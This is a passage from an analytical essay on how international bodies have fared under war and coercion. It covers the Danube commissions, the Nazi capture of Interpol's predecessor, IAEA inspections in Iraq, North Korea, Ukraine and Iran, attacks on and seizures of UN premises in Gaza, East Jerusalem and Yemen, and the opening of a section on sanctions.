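Britain argued that the 1921 statute was still in force and that changing it required the consent of every signatory (Papers Past's *British Delegate Denies Soviet Charges*). On 7 August it asked the conference to refer the question to an international court. Vyshinsky mainly argued that the foreign ministers had called for a new convention in 1946 without mentioning the 1921 statute, so the Western powers had already agreed to start afresh. He called the statute dead and said the International Court of Justice could not review a decision of the foreign ministers or of the conference. The conference rejected Britain's proposal by seven votes to three.

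The argument about 1946 is weak because an agreement to negotiate a replacement does not cancel the existing treaty if the negotiations fail. Article 7 also required the consent of every state represented on the European Commission, and Britain and France clearly refused theirs in 1948.

The Soviet Union's better argument was that the 1921 statute could not bind it because it had never been a party. Britain had conceded in earlier peace negotiations that leaving the Soviet Union out was a serious error, according to an account held by the National Library of New Zealand. But a state outside a treaty cannot release its parties from it. Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia had all concluded the 1921 statute and were still bound by their promises to Britain and France. On the modern view of treaties that create organizations, war did not automatically end those duties either.

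The Western position also had a flaw, which Kunz pointed out despite his hostility to the Soviet side. Article 42 of the statute required that every signatory be invited before any revision. Belgium, Greece and Italy were not invited, because Britain, France and the United States had agreed on a list of participants that excluded them. This weakened Britain's complaint about procedure, but it could not take away the three states' rights.

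The West was right that the 1921 statute had not lapsed, but winning in court would have restored little, because Britain and France had signed away most of the European Commission's powers at Sinaia ten years earlier and the upstream commission had only planned and supervised. The United States nevertheless told Moscow in November 1949 that it considered the statute in force for the whole river (Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé of the Soviet Union (Bazykin)*, 1949), although it was not a party and had declined an invitation to the conference that drafted it.

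### What happened to the property, debts and staff

A short protocol to the 1948 convention declared the old system "no longer in force" and disposed of what was left of both commissions.

| What the old commissions had | What the protocol did with it |
|---|---|
| European Commission's property | Gave it to the joint Romanian–Soviet administration |
| European Commission's debts to Britain, France, Russia and others | Cancelled them |
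| International Commission's remaining property | Gave most of it to the new Danube Commission |
| International Commission's debts, and the guarantees behind them | Cancelled them |
| Staff | Made no provision |

An organization that continues another one would normally take on its debts along with its property. The seven governments claimed the old commissions' assets for the new bodies but did not make them responsible for the debts, and Kunz notes that the creditors received no compensation. The new commission was also formally limited to recruiting nationals of Danubian states, which excluded British, French and Italian officials from the old commissions.

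Control of territory made this selective inheritance possible. The channel, the docks and the old European Commission's headquarters at Galatz were all in countries whose governments had signed the protocol. Courts in those countries were unlikely to enforce even a valid claim by a British creditor. The new commission also looked enough like its predecessors to be credible. It had its seat at Galatz, a duty to keep the river open, diplomatic immunity for its members and inviolable archives. Shipowners needed somebody to publish charts and coordinate rules, and no other commission remained on the lower river.

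The method worked only in territory the Soviet Union controlled. The United States refused to recognize the new Danube Commission's authority over the German and Austrian ports under American control, so in practice the river remained divided. The Western protest preserved a legal claim for a while, but the commission outlasted it, and Austria and Germany both joined in later decades.

### Taking over an organization from inside

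Germany could take over the International Criminal Police Commission, Interpol's predecessor, without replacing it. Police forces had founded the Commission in Vienna in 1923 to share information about criminals who crossed borders. No treaty between governments protected it, and Vienna's police chief had come to serve as its president, so whoever appointed the police chief also chose the president.

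After annexing Austria in March 1938, Germany removed the police chief, Michael Skubl, and installed Otto Steinhäusl, an Austrian who became a senior SS officer. Steinhäusl died in June 1940. In August the Commission's presidency passed to Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of the Gestapo and other Nazi police forces. Under Heydrich, the Commission's headquarters and files moved from Vienna to Berlin. Arthur Nebe, the head of Germany's criminal police, succeeded him as president in 1942, and Ernst Kaltenbrunner, Heydrich's successor at the Main Office, took over in 1943.

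The Commission kept its name, and its secretary-general, Oskar Dressler, kept his job under all four presidents. Germany most likely preserved the Commission because a foreign police force might answer a request from a familiar international office when it would have hesitated to help the Gestapo. If Germany had abolished the Commission, it would have kept the old files but received fewer new ones. Inviolability would not have kept the files in Vienna, because the president could consent to moving them.

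This kind of takeover takes less work than the Soviet Union's on the Danube, which required a conference, a new treaty and six ratifications. It is also harder for outsiders to notice. Britain and France knew in August 1948 that they had lost their seats, but a police officer writing to the Commission in 1939 could still address the same secretary-general in Vienna. The members could have avoided this weakness by choosing a president who did not depend on the host government for another job.

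### Russia loses its seat

The rule that the Soviet Union used to exclude Britain and France eventually worked against Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up, its section of the Danube's bank went to Ukraine and Moldova, but Russia kept the Soviet seat. Ukraine objected from the early 1990s, but no other member supported it, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Danube Commission stops Russia's powers in organization*.

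That changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Commission, by then based in Budapest, held an extraordinary session in March under its Ukrainian president, Liubov Nepop. The Danube Commission (2022) reported that the members rejected the credentials of all of Russia's representatives and barred them from every meeting until peace and Ukraine's territorial integrity within its recognized borders were restored. The members also questioned whether a country with no bank on the Danube could remain a party to the convention.

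In December 2023, after Russian missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's Danube ports, the Danube Commission told Russia to withdraw (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia is expelled from the Danube Commission*, 2023). Russia had until 29 February 2024 to leave but did not. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that from 1 March the Danube states would no longer consider themselves bound by the convention in their dealings with Russia. The Commission also fined Russia for unpaid contributions, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia excluded from Danube Commission due to its attacks on Odesa Oblast*.

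Russia could object much as Britain did in 1948, because the convention has no procedure for expelling a member and Russia had not consented to leave. The other members have a stronger answer than Vyshinsky had, because Russia no longer meets the convention's definition of a Danubian state and had attacked one of the parties. The general law of treaties also lets the other parties, if they all agree, end a treaty with a state that has seriously breached it. Under the convention, Russia would have had to take its complaint to a conciliation panel, and the Commission's chairman normally appoints that panel's deciding member.

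## What happens to nuclear inspectors when war or coercion reaches them?

The European Commission of the Danube had its own headquarters, courts and income, and still lost control of the river to whoever held its banks. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency) have much less of their own. The Vienna-based Agency checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, so its inspectors work inside plants that belong to the government they are checking. Since 1991, host governments have detained and expelled inspectors, and other governments have bombed the sites they inspect. The inspectors have nearly always returned unhurt, but their work has often stopped for years.

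### What protects an inspector

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons also signs a safeguards agreement with the Agency. It declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration. They count and weigh containers, take samples, compare buildings with their design plans, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The Agency calls the result continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that the material it measured last time is still there. The Agency aims to detect the loss of roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so it normally checks such material monthly.

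Inspectors' personal protection comes mainly from the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), which is similar to the UN's 1946 Convention. A state that accepts the agreement may not arrest or detain inspectors on a mission, seize their baggage or read their papers. Section 27 also forbids governments to expel Agency officials because of their official work. The Agency's Director General has full diplomatic immunity. Members may attach reservations when they accept the agreement and may leave it on a year's notice.

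Inspectors' right to enter a nuclear plant comes from the safeguards agreement, not the 1959 agreement, and they need the government's cooperation every day to use it. Officials have to issue visas, escort the inspectors and unlock the doors. The 1959 agreement requires them only to handle visas "as speedily as possible". Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state can also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran used this power to exclude several of the Agency's most experienced enrichment specialists, without arresting or expelling anyone.

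If a government refuses access, the Agency can complain to its 35-member Board of Governors, which can report the state to the UN Security Council, but the Agency has no police to force entry. An inspector can therefore be safe but unable to travel to a plant, or can reach the plant and learn little because the operator keeps the important rooms locked.

### Iraq: detention and two withdrawals

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. On 23 September that year, a team under the American inspector David Kay searched a Baghdad building and found documents on nuclear weapons work. Iraqi officials seized them and returned only some. The next day, at another building, the 44 inspectors refused to hand over the documents they had found, and Iraqi forces kept them in the car park for four days. The team spoke to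 headquarters and journalists by satellite telephone. On 28 September, Iraq let the inspectors leave with the documents in return for a joint inventory.

Iraq had taken away the inspectors' freedom to move, but they could still do their job because they already had the evidence. Iraq also had more to fear than the host state in most later cases, because it had just lost a war and the Security Council was united against it.

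On 16 December 1998 the Agency withdrew its inspectors from Iraq, along with those of UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for Iraq's other weapons. Hours later the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The inspectors had all left safely, but Iraq did not let disarmament inspections resume until 27 November 2002. The Agency made one short visit each January from 2000 to 2002, under Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement, to check uranium that Iraq had declared. These visits could confirm that the declared uranium was still in place, but the main concern was undeclared nuclear work.

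Iraq also had a real grievance by then. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. Any government that wants to keep inspectors out can cite this case, and its fear of spying is hard to dismiss.

On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the Agency's Director General, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which was admitting them at the time. The inspectors left again on 18 March, after the United States advised them to go, and the invasion began two days later. The 1959 agreement restrains the government that receives inspectors, but it does not prevent a third country from ending their work by announcing that it is about to bomb.

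### North Korea: two expulsions

North Korea removed seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in December 2002, then ordered the inspectors out. They left on 31 December, and ten days later the government announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors came back in 2007 under a deal to shut down the Yongbyon reactor. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and the government expelled the inspectors again. They left on 16 April, and North Korea carried out its second nuclear test on 25 May.

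Nobody harmed the inspectors on either occasion. The 1959 agreement bans expelling officials, but it binds only members of the Agency, and North Korea had withdrawn in 1994. Once its inspectors were gone, the Agency had to follow Yongbyon mostly through satellite images, which can show steam and lorries but not how much plutonium is in a building.

### Ukraine: working under an occupier

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. On 1 September Rafael Grossi, the Agency's current Director General, led a team across the front line to the plant and left some of its members there. The Agency later stationed staff at Ukraine's other nuclear plants too, and by September 2024 it had kept staff at Zaporizhzhia for two years (IAEA, 2024).

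The staff work mainly on nuclear safety, checking whether the plant has cooling water and outside power and reporting nearby explosions. An independent witness is valuable when each side accuses the other of endangering a reactor. According to *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (Kitsell, 2025), agency teams also do this on the Ukrainian side of the front, where they reported the disconnection of a power line at the Khmelnytskyi plant on 30 October 2025.

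Getting people in and out of Zaporizhzhia has been the hardest part. For the first two and a half years, each new team drove through Ukrainian-held territory and crossed the front line, so both armies had to hold their fire. On 10 December 2024, a drone wrecked the back of an Agency car during one of these rotations. The driver was unhurt, and Ukraine and Russia blamed each other. Early in 2025, fighting delayed the next rotation for weeks and kept the team at the plant well past its planned departure. Immunity from detention didn't help the team because nobody had arrested them.

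In early March 2025 the Agency brought in the replacements through Russian-held territory for the first time. Ukraine protested that Russia had forced this route on the Agency to undermine Ukrainian sovereignty. Ukraine had a point, since a visitor who enters through Russian checkpoints appears to accept Russian control. But otherwise the Agency would have had to leave the staff where they were or give up the mission.

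The Agency handles this problem by separating practical dealings from legal ones. Russia claimed the plant by decree in October 2022, and its state nuclear company, Rosatom, controls the site, so the Agency negotiates with Rosatom and the Russian authorities over access and safety. It still treats the plant as Ukrainian and applies safeguards there under its agreement with Ukraine. This has worked fairly well, although it depends on Russia tolerating the contradiction. Russia also benefits from the mission, because it can cite the inspectors' presence as evidence that it runs the plant responsibly.

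Agency staff who live at a plant may still not have access to all of it. For long periods the operators have kept them out of parts of the turbine halls and off some reactor roofs. As a result, the staff could not confirm or rule out Ukraine's suspicion that Russia had placed explosives or military equipment there, even though they were on site every day.

### Iran: the war of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Agency's Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel attacked Iran. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the fighting ended on 24 June.

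The IAEA stopped all inspections when the attacks began, but its inspectors remained in Iran. Israel National News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they had been confined in Tehran since 13 June. When the fighting stopped, the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025) described them as ready to return to the nuclear sites, but they never did.

Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the Agency, and the president signed the law on 2 July. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the law bars inspectors unless Iran receives guarantees for the safety of its nuclear facilities and personnel. The Agency could not give those guarantees, because it has no influence over Israeli or American aircraft.

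Threats against Grossi made matters worse. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that a hardline newspaper had called for him to be tried and executed as an Israeli agent. According to FDD (2025), a judicial official suggested trying him in his absence, and Ali Larijani, later head of Iran's National Security Council, promised to "settle the score" with him after the war. FDD is an American think tank that campaigns against the Iranian government, but the Agency itself confirmed that Austria had given Grossi a police guard from its Cobra unit. A trial would have violated his diplomatic immunity, but immunity could not protect him from an assassin, so he needed the police.

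The Agency withdrew its last inspectors by road on 4 July for safety reasons. The war had not harmed them, but they had carried out no inspections in three weeks.

### What inspectors have seen since

Inspectors returned to the Russian-fuelled Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August 2025. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume at all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The UN sanctions that Britain, France and Germany had moved to restore took effect again on 28 September. Nineteen of the Board's 35 members voted on 20 November for a resolution demanding full compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

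The end of the deal changed less than one might expect, because Iran kept admitting inspectors to sites that had not been bombed. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists 13 undamaged facilities, eight damaged ones and the new plant at Isfahan. The table combines this report, submitted to the Board and dated 27 February, with the Agency's later statements.

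| Period | What inspectors visited | What they did not visit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | Nothing | Everything |
| Late August to November 2025 | Three facilities at Bushehr and four in Tehran | Six undamaged facilities, all damaged ones, the new Isfahan plant |
| December 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Five more undamaged facilities and a small store of nuclear material | One unfinished power plant, all damaged facilities, the new Isfahan plant |
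| 28 February to May 2026 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Bushehr | Everything else |
| 12–15 September 2026 | Bushehr | Everything else |

By late February 2026, inspectors had been to 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities in Iran, and the other one contained no nuclear material. But they could not enter any of the declared enrichment plants or the stores of highly enriched uranium. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of that uranium, but the Agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

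On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the Agency again stopped all inspections. Grossi had attended American–Iranian talks in Geneva two days earlier. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). An Iranian official replied within hours that such issues would be settled only in a final agreement that lifted all sanctions (DW, 2026). Iran says the United States broke the memorandum three weeks after signing it and resumed its attacks.

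### Can a state under attack refuse inspectors?

Iran denies that it has suspended its obligations. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the Board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that war had made safe access "materially impossible". He cited the treaty law rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances. He also pointed out that the Agency had stopped first, by withdrawing its inspectors for safety reasons.

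This last point is true, and it shows the dilemma the Agency faces in every war. Keeping inspectors in the country risks their lives and gives the government potential hostages. If the Agency withdraws them, the government can later say that the Agency itself thought inspections were too dangerous.

Iran's argument is reasonable for the days when bombs were falling, but it doesn't explain the pattern of access since. Attacks in the spring of 2026 damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr in June even though the conflict was continuing. It has also refused to report where its enriched uranium is, which it could do without putting inspectors in danger.

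A more serious objection to reporting is that the information might leak. If Iran told the Agency where the uranium was and the United States found out, American forces would know where to bomb. In November 2026 Iran complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed the need for confidentiality, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). What happened in Iraq in the 1990s gives this fear some basis. The International Law Commission's draft articles would also let a state suspend treaty duties that are incompatible with defending itself.

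A safeguards agreement exists to reassure other countries when they distrust a government most, so it would be worth little if distrust were a reason to suspend it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and Iran has not done so. The Agency offered to discuss how to report on and visit the damaged sites while taking account of Iran's security concerns, but in February 2026 it wrote that it had received no sign that Iran was willing to start those discussions. On balance, Iran had good grounds to delay visits but much weaker grounds to withhold all information for a year and a half.

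Iran's opponents overstate their case too. Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, told the Board that safeguards "cannot be suspended under any circumstances". She acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections but did not mention that one of the four governments had bombed the facilities. The Agency's members have previously resolved that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. The 1959 agreement does not protect the bombed facilities, because they belong to Iran and not to the Agency.

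The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against and can veto any new sanctions. In November Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks.

The Agency's last estimate is that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, on 13 June 2025, the day the first bombs fell. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments told the Board on 19 November 2026 that inspectors had long been ready to return. At that time, the Agency still did not know where the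 uranium was.

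## What protects United Nations premises when fighting reaches them?

The United Nations runs schools, clinics, warehouses and offices in war zones, and the 1946 Convention makes them inviolable. The UN maintains that this protection holds even when an army has a pressing military reason to attack. Armies and armed groups have nevertheless hit UN buildings in Gaza in several wars. Israel has also taken over UN sites in East Jerusalem, where there was no battle, and the Houthi authorities in Yemen have raided UN offices and imprisoned dozens of staff. The UN has won most of the legal arguments but has had little success recovering its buildings or freeing its staff.

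### Military need and the law of armed conflict

The clearest statement of the UN's position comes from an inquiry into nine incidents during the Gaza war of December 2008 and January 2009. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed a four-member board, headed by Ian Martin, to investigate them. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Letter dated 4 May 2009 from the Secretary-General* (2009), no member state may argue that hostilities allow the inviolability of UN premises to be "qualified or overridden by demands of military expediency". The board applied the same principle to UN property, such as vehicles.

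The law of armed conflict protects UN buildings as civilian objects. A building loses that protection while its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker must take precautions, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the advantage.

| Situation | UN immunity, as the UN reads it | Law of armed conflict |
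|---|---|---|
| A missile hits a UN school with no fighters inside | Breach | Unlawful if the attacker aimed at the school or failed to take proper precautions |
| A bomb aimed at the building next door damages a UN clinic | Breach | Lawful if the target was military, the attacker took precautions and the civilian harm was not excessive |
| Fighters shoot from a UN building and the enemy shoots back | Breach, as long as the building is still UN premises | Lawful within the same limits |

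In the second situation, on 6 January 2009, Israel bombed an apartment building in Bureij about 20 metres from a clinic run by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. A small missile had struck the building ten minutes earlier, apparently as a warning, but nobody had warned the UN. The explosion injured nine employees and three patients, one of whom later died. The board could not tell whether Hamas was using the building, a fact that could have been decisive under the law of armed conflict. It held Israel responsible anyway, because the bomb had damaged UN premises.

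The main practical advantage of the UN's strict position is that the UN can claim for damage without proving what the attacker knew or intended, and without seeing the attacker's intelligence. But the position is much less convincing in the third situation, because soldiers under fire from a UN school would have no lawful way to shoot back, and no army is likely to accept that.

UN immunity also does not protect people outside UN premises. Israeli mortar shells that landed near an UNRWA school in Jabalia injured seven people inside and killed an estimated 30 to 40 outside, according to the UN's humanitarian office and local rights groups. The board held Israel responsible for the injuries inside the school. It could refer only to the law of armed conflict for the deaths outside, and said it lacked the means to investigate them properly.

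### The 2009 inquiry and Israel's payment

The board found Israel responsible in seven of the nine incidents. It concluded that a Palestinian rocket, most likely fired by Hamas, had damaged a World Food Programme warehouse, and it could not determine who had hit a school in Khan Younis.

The worst damage to property came on 15 January, when Israeli artillery hit UNRWA's headquarters compound in Gaza City. The UN had given Israel the compound's coordinates, and 600 to 700 civilians were sheltering there. Staff repeatedly telephoned their Israeli contacts, who assured them that the firing would stop, but it went on for more than two hours. Burning white phosphorus landed under a fuel truck, and two employees went out during the shelling to move it. The fire still destroyed warehouses full of food and medicine. The board called the shelling grossly negligent and reckless.

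Israeli officials had said that Palestinian fighters were shooting from the compound and from the school in Jabalia. The board found both claims untrue and concluded that nobody had carried out military activity from inside UN premises in any of the nine incidents. The commander of Israel's Gaza Division confirmed that his forces had found no munitions in UNRWA schools.

In a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *United Nations*, Israel called the report "tendentious, patently biased" and said its own inquiries had proved that its forces did not intentionally fire at UN installations. The two sides were closer than this suggests. The board described only one incident as a direct and intentional strike on UN premises, a missile that killed three young men at a school in Gaza City, and its other findings did not depend on intent. But Israel had a fair complaint about the procedure,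 because the UN was investigating attacks on itself and published only a summary of the 184-page report.

The board estimated the damage for which Israel was responsible at just over $11 million. Israel rejected the board's findings, but in January 2010 it paid the UN $10.5 million, and the UN treated its financial claims as settled.

Despite the payment, UN premises were hit again during the Gaza war of July and August 2014. A second board examined ten incidents, and UN Watch's *Full Text* (2015) reproduces its summary. The board attributed seven incidents at UN schools to Israeli fire, which killed at least 44 people. It also found that Palestinian armed groups had hidden weapons in three empty UN schools and had probably fired from two of them. Israel's complaint about the misuse of UN buildings therefore had a factual basis that it had lacked in the 2009 incidents.

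### Gaza since October 2023

The war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 has been far deadlier for the UN. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025) reports that it had killed 366 UN personnel in Gaza by 20 August 2025, all but six of them from UNRWA. Many died at home with their families, so the figure does not measure attacks on UN premises. But UNRWA has counted damage to more than 300 of its installations, compared with the 36 schools, seven health centres and two distribution centres it reported damaged after the 2009 war.

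In January 2024 Israel alleged that UNRWA employees had taken part in the October 2023 attack, that Hamas had taken over UNRWA premises for military purposes, and that the agency had long ago lost its neutrality. The UN's internal investigators examined 19 employees and found that nine may have been involved. The UN dismissed those nine. Israel also says that a Hamas commander it killed in October 2024 worked for UNRWA, which the agency confirmed, according to Hit 96.7's *World court says Israel must ensure basic needs in Gaza are met* (2025).

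A separate independent panel reported in April 2024 that UNRWA had more thorough neutrality rules than comparable organizations but still had problems enforcing them. The evidence against individual employees was serious, but because UNRWA employed about 13,000 people in Gaza, it did not show that Hamas controlled the agency. The International Court of Justice later found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant share of UNRWA's employees belonged to Hamas or other armed groups.

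The allegation about buildings is harder to assess. In February 2024 the Israeli army showed journalists a tunnel containing computer equipment beneath UNRWA's headquarters in Gaza City. UNRWA replied that its staff had left the compound in October 2023 and that it had not known what was underneath. If this is true, it shows that an organization may know little about a building it has had to abandon.

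### The advisory opinion of October 2025

On 28 October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws to end UNRWA's operations. One banned the agency from what Israel considers its own territory, including East Jerusalem, and the other ended official cooperation with it. In December the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on Israel's obligations, as an occupying power and as a UN member, toward the UN, other organizations and other states working in the occupied Palestinian territory. The request passed with 137 states in favour, according to AURDIP's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Israel's Obligations* (2025).

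The Assembly did not ask whether Israel had broken those obligations, and the Court did not say. The opinion does not bind Israel, because the Assembly requested it under its ordinary power to seek legal advice rather than under Section 30 of the 1946 Convention.

The Court held that immunities continue during war and occupation, and that a school or clinic counts as UN premises if its services are part of the agency's mandate. It also said that if the UN loses control of a building during fighting, the UN decides whether the building is still UN premises, and states may disregard that decision only for "the most compelling reasons". The Court gave the same weight to the Secretary-General's judgment on whether an employee was acting in an official capacity.

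This partly solves the problem of fighters in a UN building, because the UN can declare that the building is no longer its own. But the UN has to know what is happening inside, and it may not if its staff have fled. The Court also wrote only that military damage "may" violate the Convention. This caution is understandable, since the judges had no need to decide when a particular strike would be a breach, but it means the Court did not fully endorse the position the UN took in 2009.

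Ten of the eleven judges supported the findings on immunities, and the Court's vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, voted against them. She thought the majority had paid too little attention to Israel's evidence of Hamas infiltration and to the difficulty of fighting in a crowded city where Hamas uses schools and hospitals. She also argued that UNRWA's presence in Israel depends on Israel's consent, so Israel could lawfully ban it there. The majority agreed that the UN needs a state's consent to work on its territory, but held that an occupying power cannot make that decision alone in territory over which it has no sovereignty. Sebutinde's argument therefore holds for an office in Tel Aviv, but holds for East Jerusalem only if one accepts Israel's claim to the area, which the UN Security Council has declared void.

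Judge Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo voted with the majority on every point but dissented in part because he thought it should have gone further and addressed the consequences of Israel's violations. Judge Sarah Cleveland added that Hamas and other armed groups, whatever their legal status, must also respect the inviolability of UN premises, and that one side's breach does not excuse another's.

Israel's foreign ministry rejected the opinion as an attempt to impose political measures on the country, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion issued on the obligations of Israel*.

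### How UNRWA lost its sites in East Jerusalem

In January 2025 Israel gave UNRWA six days to leave its premises in East Jerusalem. The agency's staff left the headquarters compound in Sheikh Jarrah, but the UN still regarded it as UN premises. On 8 December 2025, less than seven weeks after the Court's opinion, Israeli police and city officials entered the compound over unpaid property tax and raised an Israeli flag. Later that month the Knesset passed a law that cut off water and electricity to UNRWA and allowed the government to take over its East Jerusalem sites. Bulldozers began demolishing the headquarters in January 2026.

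On 24 August 2026, Israeli forces took over UNRWA's Kalandia Training Centre, one of the oldest UN vocational schools for Palestinian refugees. Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the "unlawful entry" and demanded the centre's return, according to Arab News' *UN chief blasts ‘unlawful’ Israeli entry into UNRWA’s Kalandia center* (2026). A senior UNRWA official said the centre was the agency's last major facility in Jerusalem, according to Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026).

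Israel justified these seizures by citing its own laws and property claims, along with allegations of terrorism, rather than military need. Israeli officials said that the Jewish National Fund had owned the Kalandia site since 1937, and the city plans to open a school there, according to Wiredesk's *Israeli forces seize UNRWA training centre in occupied East Jerusalem* (2026), a summary of press reports. In a similar dispute over facilities in Shuafat, the city also plans schools but denies UNRWA's claim that it took the facilities over (The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute*).

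The ownership argument is weak because the Court's test for UN premises depends on how the UN uses a building, so a landlord's title would not entitle the police to enter. The argument is still useful to Israel because it makes the seizure of a UN school look like an ordinary property case. It also lets the government replace the agency's services with its own, which will make the site harder to return.

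### Yemen: when the staff cannot leave

The Houthis are an armed movement that has controlled Yemen's capital, Sanaa, since 2014. On 31 May 2024 they began detaining dozens of people who worked for the UN and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). They later raided several agencies' offices and the compound in Sanaa where UN staff lived. By 4 January 2026 they were holding at least 69 UN employees, all Yemeni, up from 59 in November 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Houthi detentions halting aid in crisis hit Yemen*, 2026).

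The Houthis were holding 77 current and former UN staff at the most recent count, reported in October by the Indian newspaper Patrika in *यमन में हूतियों की कैद में 77 UN कर्मचारी* (2026). That count may include Mohammad el Shami, an employee of the UN human rights office whom the Houthis had held since June 2024. His family learned on 30 October that he had died more than a month earlier. Two weeks later the UN was still asking for his body and an explanation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN rights chief demands Houthis return body of Yemeni staff member* (2026). Earlier, in February 2025, a World Food Programme employee died in Houthi custody.

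Houthi prosecutions of UN and civil society staff have accelerated. On 23 August 2026 the Houthis sent at least six detainees, including a UN employee and a UN consultant, to a special prosecutor in Sanaa (Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026)). By early October at least eight human rights and aid workers faced prosecution, according to *Yémen : Les Houthis poursuivent en justice des employés de l’ONU* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. The charges relate to spying and can carry the death penalty, which a Houthi court imposed on 17 other people for spying in November 2025.

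A spying charge is an effective way around a UN employee's immunity. Ordinary staff are immune only for official acts, and a prosecutor can argue that spying is not one. The International Court of Justice has said that the Secretary-General's judgment on whether an act was official deserves the greatest weight. But the Houthis, who hold the prisoners, are not a recognized government, and no state can sue them before the Court.

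Nationality also affects how safe staff are. Nuclear inspectors have nearly always come home unhurt, partly because they are foreigners on short missions whose governments would react if they disappeared. The UN's Yemeni employees live with their families under the Houthi authorities who arrest them. The agencies cannot work without these employees (Ahmad 2026, *How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen’s humanitarian lifeline*) but probably cannot protect them.

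### What each remedy achieved

Inquiries were most useful when they supported later action. The 2009 board gave the UN a list of damage, with costs, to present to Israel. The investigation of UNRWA's own employees was just as useful, because it let the Court cite action the UN had taken against suspects. Without that investigation, Israel's claim that the UN was sheltering suspects would have been much stronger.

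Compensation is the only one of these remedies that got something tangible from the government responsible. It suited the damage of 2009 because the losses could be valued in money and Israel did not want to keep the wrecked warehouses. It would work badly in East Jerusalem, because a government that wants the land could treat compensation as the purchase price.

The Court's opinion has not returned any building to UNRWA. It is probably most useful to other governments, which can now rely on it when they decide whether to fund the agency or object to a seizure. Guterres has threatened a referral under Section 30. The resulting ruling would bind Israel, but the Court could not enforce it.

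Suspending work pressures an authority only if that authority wants the work to continue. In January 2009 UNRWA stopped all staff movements in Gaza after Israeli soldiers fired on one of its convoys. Israeli defence officials promised better coordination the same day, so the agency resumed work. Six days later shells hit its headquarters. In February 2025 the UN suspended its operations in Saada, the Houthis' home province, after the Houthis detained eight more of its employees. The detentions continued, and people in Saada lost aid.

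Relocation protects an office better than it protects the people who worked there. In September 2025 the UN moved its top official in Yemen from Sanaa to Aden, where the internationally recognized government is based. The move put the official and the new office beyond the Houthis' reach, but Yemeni employees could not easily leave their homes and relatives. The number of detained staff kept rising over the following year.

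## What happens when sanctions split an organization or are aimed at it?

The authorities had to enter buildings or arrest people to stop the UN's work in Sanaa and East Jerusalem. Sanctions can do similar damage from abroad. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, governments pushed several international organizations to cut off Russian participants. The Bank for International Settlements did so within about two weeks. The physics laboratory CERN took almost three years, and ITER, a fusion project in France, kept Russia as a partner.

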